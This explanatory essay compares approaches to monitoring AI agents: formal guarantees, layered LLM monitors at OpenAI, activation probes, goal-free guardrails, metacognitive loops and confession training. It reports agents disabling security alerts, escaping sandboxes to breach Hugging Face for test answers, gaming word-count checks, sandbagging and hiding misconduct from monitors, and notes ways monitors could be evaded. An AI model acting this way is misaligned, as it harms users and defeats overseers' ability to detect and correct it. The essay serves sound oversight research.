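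The same reasoning applies to an AI agent if R is the set of states from which the company could restore its data. A monitor could let the agent delete any table that has a working backup stored somewhere the agent cannot reach. At PocketOS, the deletion also erased the backups, so this monitor would have refused it without judging what the user wanted. But the monitor would not help with a confidential email, which no one can reliably recall once it is sent. There is also no equivalent of the 747's control laws that could take over and finish tidying the database.

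### The difficulty of writing the rule

The main objection to simple monitors is that nobody can write down a rule for "did what the user meant". Suppose a company asks an agent to remove duplicates from a customer database, and its rule is that no two records may share an email address. The agent could satisfy that rule by deleting every record. The company could add that every customer must still have a record, but then it has to define a customer. A couple who share an email address might be one customer or two, and the person who requested the cleanup may never have considered the question.

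Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty with a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the world, so the specification would need a very detailed model of the world. Forbidding only advice that the chatbot believes is harmful would require a reliable way to extract its beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases.

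A measurable substitute for harm, such as the number of complaints, might track harm well in ordinary use but can stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it. For example, the system might learn to give bad advice that nobody complains about. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. It is a particular problem for simple monitors because a more capable system is likely to find more ways to satisfy the written rule while defeating its purpose.

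Anthropic's classifier doesn't need a formal rule because a language model interprets the user's own words. Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of specifying safety from 0, for no specification, to 7, for an account of everything people might want in every context. A specification in ordinary language that an opaque AI system interprets is at level 2. Hand-written formal rules for limited properties, such as the rule about confidential files, are at level 3. That rule is more dependable than the classifier's judgement but covers far fewer of the ways an agent can go wrong.

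### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers can obtain strong guarantees for advanced AI. Their approach, called guaranteed safe AI, has three components. A **world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable. A **verifier** produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least a reliable upper limit on the probability that it does not.

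For a self-driving car, the specification might include rules of the road and a limit on the risk of a collision. The world model would cover other vehicles, pedestrians, the weather and the car's own parts. The verifier would show that the risk stays within the limit in every situation the model covers. While the car is on the road, a monitor would check that the model's assumptions still hold, and a backup system with a more limited specification would take over if they did not. This resembles Sha's arrangement but adds a check on the designers' assumptions.

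The example also shows that a specification for a whole system can be easier to write than one for its parts. Nobody has a formal definition of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, but "the car does not hit anyone" is fairly easy to state in terms of positions and speeds. A company could similarly require that every change to its database be reversible for 30 days. This would limit the damage if the agent misunderstood the user, but it would not establish whether the agent had done what the user meant.

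A proof about the world model applies to the real world only as far as the model is accurate. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model will do so in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error probability of 1 in 10,000 per step, this lower bound is about 90% over 1,000 steps. Raising it to 99% would require an error probability of about 1 in 100,000.

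Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complicated for any such model by arguing that a model can represent its own uncertainty. For instance, it could allow for a set of ways a person might behave, and the proof would have to cover all of them. They add that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes these explicit.

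The paper also argues that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would itself show that accurate models are possible. This is less convincing, because such an AI might contain an accurate model in a form that nobody can read, and guaranteed safe AI needs one that people can inspect. The paper concedes that there may be a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in modelling human behaviour.

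Their case is stronger for narrow goals. They suggest computers that provably refuse a login without the right credentials, and DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. In both cases, an expert can state what the machine must never do without defining harm in general.

### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The largest test of these ideas for which figures are public is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 under Dalrymple, its first director, and aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would let another AI act in fields such as energy networks and clinical trials only with mathematical guarantees of safety. The programme has since changed course considerably.

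In late 2025 the agency cancelled the part of the programme that would have given a non-profit £18 million to develop specialised AI for this purpose. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. The agency moved the money into tools for writing and checking proofs, and dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems.

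Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. The programme originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann judges that timely international agreement on this has become less likely. The programme, which is due to finish at the end of 2027, now aims to help AI agents produce software with proofs of correctness, starting with cybersecurity.

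ARIA is putting £22 million into eight projects to test whether AI can help prove the security of software and hardware in real use. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Under the *Safeguarded AI* call for proposals, teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group attacks each verified system to look for weaknesses the proof did not cover.

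HACMS, an earlier programme at the American defence research agency DARPA, provides some precedent for this. It used formally verified components, such as the seL4 microkernel (the small core of an operating system), which withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with a crew. But as Ammann notes, the effort of writing proofs has historically grown steeply with the size of the system, and the current programme is a bet that AI can reduce that effort.

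The plan still depends mainly on proofs being easier to check than to find. AI agents would search for the proofs, and a small trusted program would check them. Dalrymple points out that this checker is much harder for an AI to cheat than an ordinary set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case, including those nobody thought to test.

However, the programme has shifted from checking an AI's actions in the world, as a gatekeeper would have done, to mostly checking software that an AI has written. Software is easier to verify because engineers can often state precisely what a component such as a firewall must do. Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will still have to examine carefully. The checker would accept a valid proof that a firewall meets its specification even if the specification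 left out a route that an attacker could use.

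## The case for using AI models to watch other AI models

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a user at the company who told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took the instruction to cover notifications from a monitoring system and disabled a set of security alerts. An engineer could have written a rule against disabling alerts, but only by anticipating this mistake. A colleague watching the agent would not have needed the rule, because the user clearly did not mean the security alerts.

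People who favour AI monitors argue that a language model can do what that colleague would have done, and that no company could hire enough people to do it.

### Volume and judgement

OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 Thinking to review tens of millions of interactions by coding agents that its staff use, according to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*. At one minute each, ten million interactions would take a person about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 working years. Reading a sample does not help much when faults are rare. If one interaction in 100,000 is faulty, ten million interactions contain 100 faulty ones, and a team that reads 1% of the total can expect to see one of them.

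Many faults have no fixed form, which is a stronger reason to use a language model as a monitor than the volume of interactions. OpenAI found agents that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed validation checks that blocked them, and made up replacements for lost records without telling the user. Users sometimes want a validation check removed, so a monitor has to read the request to judge whether the removal was a fault. Volume alone would not justify using a language model, since a state machine can check ten million interactions with little compute.

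A language model can also pick up evidence that nobody defined in advance. Researchers at OpenAI had reasoning models read real conversations and look for signs in users' reactions that the assistant had not helped them. The models identified and diagnosed misbehaviour even in cases where users did not realise that anything had gone wrong. Because the method relies on users' reactions, it cannot be used on an agent that works alone overnight.

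Long tasks make judgement even more important. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described failures in a long-running model that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and added monitoring of each run's full sequence of steps, or trajectory, before restoring access to a limited group. A trajectory monitor could catch commands that are harmful only in combination, such as deleting a table and later deleting its only backup.

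A language model's judgement has no guarantee comparable to Freivalds' bound. The case for AI monitors therefore depends on their measured error rates, and on those rates still applying after the monitored systems change.

### From critics to monitors

OpenAI began training language models to find errors in the output of other models several years before it had agents to monitor. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained a model to write critiques of summaries. People who read the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who did not.

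McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They asked people to insert bugs into model-written code and describe each one as a reviewer would, then trained a critic model on these examples. On naturally occurring bugs, evaluators preferred the critic's comments to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it reported fewer of these than the critic did alone, and caught about as many real bugs.

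These critics read one finished answer and gave comments to a person, who made the decision. The monitors of 2026 read records of work that may last for hours, and several models may examine a case before any person hears of it. This removes the person who used to filter out the imaginary bugs, so a company has to find another way to do it.

### The evidence available to a monitor

In October 2026 the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued joint advice on what to monitor. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) reports that the advice contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The practices use the term "super intelligence" throughout because a recent executive order told agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence", according to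 ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

Practice 3.2 names four layers to monitor: model, harness, host and network, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. The harness is the software that runs the model in a loop and connects it to its tools, and the host is the computer on which the agent's commands run. The evidence from these layers falls roughly into four kinds:

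| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and tool calls | Which commands the agent issued, and in what order | Why it issued them, or everything an unfamiliar script did once it ran |
| Written reasoning | A plan before the agent carries it out, or the agent's reading of a request | Anything the agent did not write down |
| Internal activations | Patterns that accompany known kinds of misbehaviour, even when the text looks innocent | What the agent actually did |
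| Host and network records | Files changed, programs started and connections made, whatever the agent wrote about them | Whether the user authorised any of it |

An agent's network log may show a connection to an unknown server without showing whether the agent was downloading a software package or sending out customer data. The agent's tool calls may show which program made the connection, and its written reasoning may show why. A monitor that reads all three can also detect conflicts between them, such as an agent reporting that it worked offline when the log shows a connection.

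Security specialists disagree about which of these records companies most need to add. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop, attended by more than 400 people, were concerned that ordinary network, computer and identity monitoring may not capture prompt injection or a change in a model's behaviour. One of their priorities was to record more of the model's reasoning. In the TechRadar article, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects instead that the four layers in the October practices omit identity, meaning the accounts, tokens and permissions through which an agent acts on other companies' systems. The receiving system writes the records of this access, so the agent cannot easily alter them.

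His point becomes stronger as models' written reasoning becomes less informative. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than earlier models. Records from outside the model do not depend on what it writes, though they are poor evidence of what it was trying to do.

The agencies' definitions also depend on intent. They define a control incident as a significant action that breaks the operator's rules and that nobody instructed the agent to take. An action caused by an attacker's planted instructions does not count. The commands and connections could be identical in both cases, so a monitor would have to examine what the agent had read beforehand to tell them apart.

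Some of the agencies' advice requires no judgement from the monitor. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* mentions canaries, which are decoys placed where no agent has a legitimate reason to go. A canary could be a fake password file outside the agent's permitted area. Any agent that opens the file has left that area, and a program of a few lines can raise the alarm.

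### Activation probes

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a system that uses all these kinds of evidence in four layers, numbered 0 to 3. The early layers examine a great deal of material with little computing power, and the later ones use more computing power on fewer cases.

Layer 0 consists of activation probes. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and for each token it computes long lists of numbers, its activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads those numbers. In its simplest form it multiplies each activation hᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds the results to a constant b, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

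s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b, and score = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ).

Engineers set the weights by training the probe on labelled examples of good and bad behaviour. In a toy model with three activations, a probe might have weights (1, 2, −1) and b = −2. Activations of (0.2, 1.5, −0.4) at one token would give s = 1.6 and a score of 0.83, while activations of (0.9, 0.1, 0.3) at another would give s = −1.2 and a score of 0.23. An alarm threshold of 0.5 would flag only the first token.

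A probe adds very little computation because it reads activations the model has to compute anyway. SecurityWeek reported in August that OpenAI's classifiers inspect every token the model generates. Having a second language model read everything would take far more computation.

A high score means only that the activations resemble those in the bad examples. A probe trained on deception might flag an agent summarising a novel about a fraud, and might miss a kind of misbehaviour absent from its training. OpenAI accepts false alarms at this layer to catch as much as possible. The company is still evaluating whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), so it also sends the next layer a random 5% of the activity that the probes clear.

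The random sample has a 95% chance of missing any single fault, but it is much better at discovering a kind of fault that recurs. If the probes miss the same fault k times and the sampling is independent, the chance that at least one case reaches the reviewer is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which passes 50% at 14 cases and 90% at 45. The sample can also be used to estimate how many faults the probes miss, because each fault the reviewer finds in it represents about 20 in all the cleared activity. The estimate will be too low if the reviewer also misses some faults.

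### Reviewers and investigators

Layer 1 is a language model that reads the agent's recent conversation, written reasoning and tool use. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI staff's use of Codex, the company's coding agent, skips the probes and goes straight to this reviewer. So does the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's most advanced models, in which the models try tasks and receive rewards for good results.

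For both, the review happens at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory. OpenAI is moving towards a check at least every 30 minutes, which matters because an agent can do a lot within one turn.

OpenAI's reviewer sees the same context that the agent had when it acted, whereas Anthropic withholds some of that context from its classifier. The full context lets OpenAI's reviewer check more of the agent's claims, but misleading explanations and planted instructions can also influence it. The designs differ partly because Anthropic's classifier has to approve an action before it runs, while OpenAI's reviewer examines actions already taken and can escalate doubtful cases.

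Layer 2 is an investigating agent. It can read the monitored agent's entire history, reconstruct the order of events, find out what an evaluation was meant to test, and write and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. OpenAI uses two investigators. The security investigator looks for events that may need intervention, such as an escape from a sandbox. The alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger.

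Layer 3 compares the agent's transcript with outside evidence, including network logs, other system records and information from earlier incidents. OpenAI uses this layer only for sensitive work, such as training runs, evaluations and internal use of Codex. The security investigator then decides whether to alert a person. High-priority alerts usually reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes, and some critical alerts automatically pause the agent's work.

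Like the two stages of Anthropic's classifier, these layers reduce false alarms but miss more faults. In a hypothetical case, the reviewer wrongly flags 10% of correct runs, and each of the two later layers wrongly passes on 10% of the correct runs it receives. If their errors are independent, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.1%. But if each of the three layers recognises 90% of the real faults it receives, only about 73% of faults lead to an alert. Diario TI notes that OpenAI's post gives no actual detection rates.

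False alarms still limit the system. OpenAI wakes staff at night only for alerts about its most advanced training runs. Most other alerts reach people only during working hours, and OpenAI has switched off alerts to responders for internal Codex use. The company is developing a safeguard that would pause an agent if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

OpenAI does not let the monitors affect the rewards that models receive in training, and it keeps flagged examples in the training data. It chose this approach because it had seen models learn to hide misconduct in their written reasoning when revealing it reduced their reward. The drawback is that a model may be rewarded for behaviour that the monitor caught.

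According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, OpenAI's monitoring system covers every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as Astra. Monitoring is more limited outside the company. The monitor can pause a customer's conversation, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams, but OpenAI's staff do not routinely review flagged cases. The monitor may also have less context when OpenAI has agreed not to keep a customer's data.

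OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* places monitoring alongside sandboxes, safeguards that block actions, and model training. A monitor that misses a substantial share of faults can still be worth having alongside these other defences, provided the faults it misses do not also defeat them.

### The Hugging Face replay

OpenAI built much of this system after its own agents attacked another company. In July 2026 it was testing models on a cybersecurity benchmark in sandboxes meant to have no internet access. OpenAI had connected some sandboxes to an internal package service so that models could install software. The agents exploited an unknown flaw in that service, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, where they found test solutions in its database. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes a hack that lasted several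 days and that the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board.

OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors for those evaluations. When it later replayed the recorded behaviour with the new system running, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes its staff would have had time to stop the agents.

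The replay is good evidence that the new system can recognise this attack from the records the agents left. It is weaker evidence that the system would catch future attacks, because OpenAI strengthened it after learning what had happened. One success is also very little evidence of how often the system misses attacks, because a monitor that caught only half of such incidents would pass a single test half the time. Nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of the result.

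Replaying a recording also doesn't show how agents would respond to being monitored. The agents in July were not trying to get past these monitors, and agents that knew about them might have written less, spread their work over more steps or acted faster. In live use, the person on duty would have to pick out the real alert from a night's worth of false alarms. The 30-hour margin makes some delay tolerable, but another attack might leave much less time.

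A case in September partly answers this objection because it happened during a live training run. A model found a fault in the set-up of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used it to reach the internet from an environment meant to be isolated. According to Business Today, the monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days while it strengthened their containment.

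The model had already reached the internet when the alarm came, so the monitor shortened the breach but did not prevent it. The case also gives no evidence about breaches that went unnoticed. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take a long time to appear. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that reviewers from METR and Redwood Research had found ways for agents to avoid an earlier version of the system.

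### A guardrail without goals

OpenAI's investigators are themselves agents, but Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, argues that a system guarding against dangerous agents should not be one. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts the world without trying to change it. Among other uses, it could serve as part of a guardrail. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action will cause harm, and the guardrail would block the action if the estimate exceeded a chosen threshold.

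The Scientist AI has two parts. The first generates theories that could explain the available data, and the second uses them to answer questions. It doesn't settle on the likeliest theory but weights each theory τ by its probability given the data D. For a proposed action a, the probability of harm is

P(harm | a, D) = Σ P(τ | D) × P(harm | a, τ), summed over all the theories.

Suppose an agent is about to run an unfamiliar clean-up script. One theory is that the script deletes only temporary files. This has a probability of 90%, and if it is true, the chance of harm is 0.1%. The other theory is that the script also deletes live customer data. This has a probability of 10%, and if it is true, the chance of harm is 80%. The weighted estimate is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.8, or about 8.1%, so with a threshold of 1% the guardrail would block the script. A monitor that used only the most likely theory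 would estimate 0.1% and let the script run.

Bengio and colleagues want the Scientist AI to have no goals because a monitor with goals might have a reason to lie. It might approve an action that served its own ends, or protect another AI that shared them. Training would reward the Scientist AI for accurate probabilities, regardless of how people used its answers. It would keep no aims from one question to the next and could act only by answering. It would also treat a statement in its training data as evidence that someone said it, not as a fact, so that it would not learn to repeat claims merely because people find them persuasive.

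A system trained only to predict could still develop something like goals, and Bengio and colleagues treat preventing this as part of the research. Even without goals, the guardrail would need an account of what counts as harm, and the difficulty of giving one also makes rules for simple monitors hard to write.

The probabilities are also hard to calculate. No computer can list every theory about a real company's systems, so a neural network would have to approximate the probabilities, and small errors could matter a great deal. If the network gave the second theory about the script a probability of 0.5% instead of 10%, the estimated chance of harm would fall to about 0.5% and the script would run.

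A more cautious calculation gives some protection. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues multiply each theory's probability by the probability of harm under that theory, then use the harm estimate from the theory with the largest product. For the script, that estimate is 80%. They prove that this estimate will not be below the true probability of harm if the true theory is among those considered and there is enough data of a suitable kind. A guardrail this cautious would also block many harmless actions.

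The 2025 paper describes a research plan rather than a working system. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to carry out the plan, with about $30 million from donors. The 2024 paper tested its guardrails on a simulated agent that repeatedly chose among a few options, some of which could "explode". The simulated world was simple enough for a computer to calculate the weight of every theory exactly. Bengio's group had earlier trained language models to sample different explanations in proportion to their probability, one of the components a Scientist AI would need.

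## The case for machines that monitor and report on themselves

Anthropic's classifier does not receive the output of an agent's tools, so it sometimes cannot distinguish a job name the agent looked up from one it made up. The agent has that output, if there is any, in the text it used to produce the command.

Supporters of self-monitoring argue that this advantage is general. An outside monitor has to infer a system's goals and intermediate steps from what it can observe, while the system has already used them to choose its action. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a language model reporting on its own answer can draw on the activations it computed while producing that answer, including reasoning it never put into words, while a separate model has only the transcript.

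### One part of a mind watching another

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, proposed an early design for self-monitoring in *The Society of Mind* (1986). In the section *B-Brains*, he divides a mind into an A-brain, which senses and acts on the outside world, and a B-brain, which senses and influences only the A-brain.

Minsky suggests that the B-brain could interrupt the A-brain when it repeats itself, suppress activity that seems confused, or broaden the A-brain's view when it focuses too narrowly on details. The B-brain doesn't have to understand the task to do any of this. Minsky compares it to a management consultant, who can assess a client's strategy without knowing every detail of the client's profession.

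Suppose an agent trying to restore a database issues the same failing command 40 times. A B-brain could detect the loop by comparing each command and its result with the previous ones. A watchdog timer would miss this fault as long as the agent kept resetting the timer. But the B-brain would not detect an agent deleting the wrong table on its first attempt, because the agent's pattern of activity would look normal.

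A B-brain can also raise false alarms. In Minsky's example, an A-brain is adding a long column of numbers, which looks like a loop to a B-brain that has no information about the goal. To tell useful repetition from a loop, the B-brain would need some measure of progress, such as how many numbers remain.

The philosopher Aaron Sloman worked on a design with three layers. The reactive layer responds as soon as something triggers it, which may be how insects work. The deliberative layer can represent several possible actions and compare them before acting. The third layer, meta-management, evaluates the deliberative layer. If an agent's planner spent an hour choosing names for backup files, meta-management could interrupt it and switch it to making the backup.

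Sloman (1996) argues in *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?* that a system's ability to change strategy when things go wrong depends on what it can monitor and evaluate internally. He presents his architecture as speculative and acknowledges that his group's working programs were far less developed.

### The metacognitive loop

Anderson, Oates and colleagues (2006), in *The metacognitive loop I*, describe a simpler form of self-monitoring and report tests of it. Their loop has three steps:

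1. **Note** an anomaly by comparing what happened with what the system expected.
2. **Assess** the anomaly and the options for dealing with it.
3. **Guide** one of those options into action.

One of their examples is a robot in a race organised by DARPA that ran into a fence it could not see. It kept trying to drive forward until its operators had to shut it down to save the motors. If the robot had checked whether its position changed when its wheels turned, it could have detected that something was wrong without detecting the fence. It could then have tried another direction or called for help.

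The loop monitors the system's own performance because the world is too large and changeable to model in full, and nobody can know in advance which parts of it will matter. The system is much smaller, and its designers know which measures of performance to check. Anderson and colleagues argue that a change in the world that matters to the system will usually affect those measures.

They also added the loop to a program that directs trains in response to typed requests. If a user wrote "Send the Boston train to New York" and the program moved the wrong train, the user might reply "No, send the Boston train to New York". The original program would send the same train again. With the loop, the program treated the repeated request as a sign that it had misunderstood "the Boston train" and either chose another train in Boston or asked for the train's name.

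Cox and Perlis, in *Self-adjusting autonomous systems*, describe a version designed for many different systems. It uses probabilities to link signs of an anomaly to possible causes, and those causes to possible remedies. It then chooses the remedy with the highest expected benefit after allowing for cost.

### An experiment with changing rewards

Anderson and colleagues measured the effect of the loop on a program that learns by trial and error, using a standard method called Q-learning. The program moved around a grid of 8 by 8 squares, with a reward in each of two opposite corners. For every square s and move a, it stored a number Q(s, a), its estimate of the future reward from making that move. After each move it updated the estimate:

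Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)].

Here r is the reward for the move, s′ is the next square, and max Q(s′, b) is the highest estimate for any move b from that square. The learning rate α, set at 0.5, determines how far one experience shifts the estimate. The discount γ, set at 0.9, makes later rewards count for less. The program usually chose the move with the highest estimate but made a random move 5% of the time to keep exploring.

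After 10,000 moves, the experimenters abruptly changed the rewards. In the most severe case, a corner worth 10 became worth −10 and the other corner changed the opposite way. The program then made another 10,000 moves. The experimenters tested 22 such changes 20 times each, and measured performance as the average reward per move divided by the best average available.

Every version with a loop waited for three anomalies before it responded:

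| Version | Response to three anomalies | Average performance after the change |
|---|---|---|
| No loop | None | 0.530 |
| Simple loop, which checks only the rewards | Discard everything learned and start again | 0.545 |
| Sensitive loop, which also checks the time between rewards and the average reward | Discard everything learned and start again | 0.546 |
| Sensitive loop with more exploration | Make 80% of moves at random for 2,000 moves | 0.510 |
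| Sophisticated loop | Start again or explore more, depending on severity | 0.567 |

The sophisticated loop scored each anomaly for severity. For example, a valuable reward that had become a penalty scored 4, while an unusually long wait for a reward and a drop in average performance each scored 2. Together these three score 8, which is above the threshold of 7 for starting again, so the program would discard what it had learned. Three anomalies that scored 1 each would only make it explore more for a while.

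The sophisticated loop improved average performance by about 7% over no loop. A loop helped most when the rewards changed drastically. When the corners merely swapped values of 19 and 21, the simple loop did worse than no loop because it discarded knowledge that was still nearly correct. The sensitive loop sometimes reacted to minor fluctuations and started again three or four times in a single run. Extra exploration lowered the average over the whole period but improved performance later. Over the last 2,000 moves, the version that explored at random scored 0.70, compared with 0.60 for no loop.

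Anderson and colleagues express this trade-off as a condition. A loop improves performance if

D × V > F × I,

where D is the number of real changes it detects, V is the average gain from responding to one, F is the number of false alarms, and I is the average cost of an unnecessary response. If a correct response gains 50 units of reward and a needless one costs 10, the loop is worthwhile as long as there are fewer than five false alarms for each real detection. This leaves out the cost of running the loop.

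The experiment also revealed a weakness of monitoring from the inside. The sophisticated loop's only evidence was the program's own experience, which the program's habits limited. A program that has learned to avoid a corner because it contains a penalty rarely goes back, so it may not detect that the penalty has become a reward. For this reason, the sophisticated loop underestimated the severity of some of the largest changes and did worse on them than the sensitive loop.

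A metacognitive loop would help even less with the agent that deleted a table called "customers_old". The agent expected the table to disappear, and it did, so the loop would have no anomaly to note. To recognise this fault, the agent would have to compare its action with the user's instructions instead of its own expectations.

### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train a model to make that comparison. After the model has answered a user, a further message asks it for a report, which OpenAI calls a confession. The confession has three parts:

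- a list of the explicit and implicit instructions that the answer should have satisfied
- an analysis of whether the answer satisfied each one
- any uncertainties, ambiguities or difficult judgement calls.

During training, a second model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score has no effect on the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated on a test keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for reporting it. Barak and colleagues compare this to an anonymous tip line where the caller can collect a reward for turning themselves in.

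In one example, a user asked for a letter from a chef with sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the real counts were different. In its confession, it listed the required word counts as an instruction and reported that it had not complied.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke cheating, rule-breaking, invented facts and scheming. On average across these tests, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess 4.4% of the time.

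OpenAI's 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. The miss rate, which is the share of faults the model failed to confess, is therefore higher unless the model misbehaved every time. If it had misbehaved in 40% of cases, for example, the miss rate would be 11%. OpenAI's announcement does not give an average false-alarm rate.

OpenAI says that in almost all the misses the model was confused, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because it had not recognised its mistake. This is reassuring about deliberate deception, but many of the faults a monitor needs to catch are honest mistakes. The agent that disabled security alerts at OpenAI had understood "do not send messages on Slack" to cover those alerts. If it had written a confession based on the same misreading, it would probably have listed that instruction and reported that it had complied.

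### Why honest reporting may be easier to learn

Training a model to report honestly seems to face the same problem as training it to behave well, because a model that can fool the judge of its answers might also fool the judge of its confessions. Barak and colleagues reply that the two kinds of training reward different strategies.

In their example, a model is given a hard programming task. An honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance, so the trick earns more reward on average. Suppose a false denial also has a 50% chance of fooling the judge of the confession. The model could instead describe the trick and show where it is in the code. If the judge recognises this as true more than half the time, an honest confession earns more than a denial.

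The argument relies on an answer being easier to check than to find. A judge that could not find a trick in a long program may easily confirm it once the model points it out. A more blatant trick should also be easier to prove.

OpenAI tested this argument by using the same weak judge for both the answers and the confessions. The tasks again required sentences with exact word counts, and the judge was poor at counting. During training, the model learned to fool the judge with false labels in its answers. Its confessions became more accurate over the same period, until it confessed in nearly 100% of the cases where it had not complied.

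The result supports the argument because the model had already learned to fool the judge that assessed its confessions. But anyone can verify an admission about a word count by counting the words. If a model subtly weakened a piece of research, it might be harder to prove a true admission or disprove a false denial.

OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept that used relatively little computation and data. Because the judge does not need to be told in advance whether the model misbehaved, Barak and colleagues hope to include confessions throughout ordinary training. Confessions remained effective when the model wrote no reasoning before its answer.

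### Results from the 2026 follow-up

Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to report a failure to comply rather than uncertainty. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because it seldom claimed a fault then even before training.

Results seemed to get worse on one test, which involved sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. The model had learned that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. After training, it often admitted giving wrong answers but did not explain that it was trying to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues consider most of these cases borderline. But the omission is serious for a developer, because the wrong answers alone look like a lack of ability.

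They also tested whether confessions would help an outside monitor that normally reads a model's written reasoning. A monitor given the confession often did worse than one given the reasoning, though adding the confession to the reasoning sometimes helped. The comparison may be unfair to confessions, because several of the tests checked whether a hint had influenced an answer, not whether the model had done anything wrong. Written reasoning can also reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about, which a confession may omit because its structure is fixed.

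### What honest reporting requires

The argument for confessions depends on rewarding the confession separately from the main answer. Let q be the chance that the judge accepts a true admission and p the chance that it accepts a false denial, and suppose that an accepted confession earns one unit of reward, whether it admits or denies a fault. Admitting a fault then earns more on average than denying it if q > p. If an admission also reduced the reward for the main answer by c, it would earn more only if q − c > p. With q = 0.9 and p = 0.5, any penalty above 0.4 would make denial the better strategy.

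The judge must also reject false admissions, or a model could earn reward by confessing to faults it had not committed. Models sometimes confess falsely even without being trained with such a reward. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 40 questions about each of four traits, including inventing citations and self-promotion, to models that had not been trained to have those traits. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct falsely confessed on 17.5% to 20% of the questions, while two of Alibaba's Qwen models did so on 0% to 2.5%. If one run in 1,000 were faulty and a model falsely confessed after 2.5% of its correct runs, it would make about 25 false confessions for every real fault.

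False confessions can also be detailed. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested models with implanted hidden traits and found that confession rates varied greatly with the trait and the wording of the question. A comparison model with no implanted trait described a specific, harmful-sounding goal, taking most of the details from the question.

Training must also reward honest reporting directly. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when it does not. Their task was to combine four numbers to reach a target, so a program could check every answer. They took a small model that already reported many of its failures and trained it further, rewarding only correct answers. They repeated this training 20 times, changing only the random choices involved.

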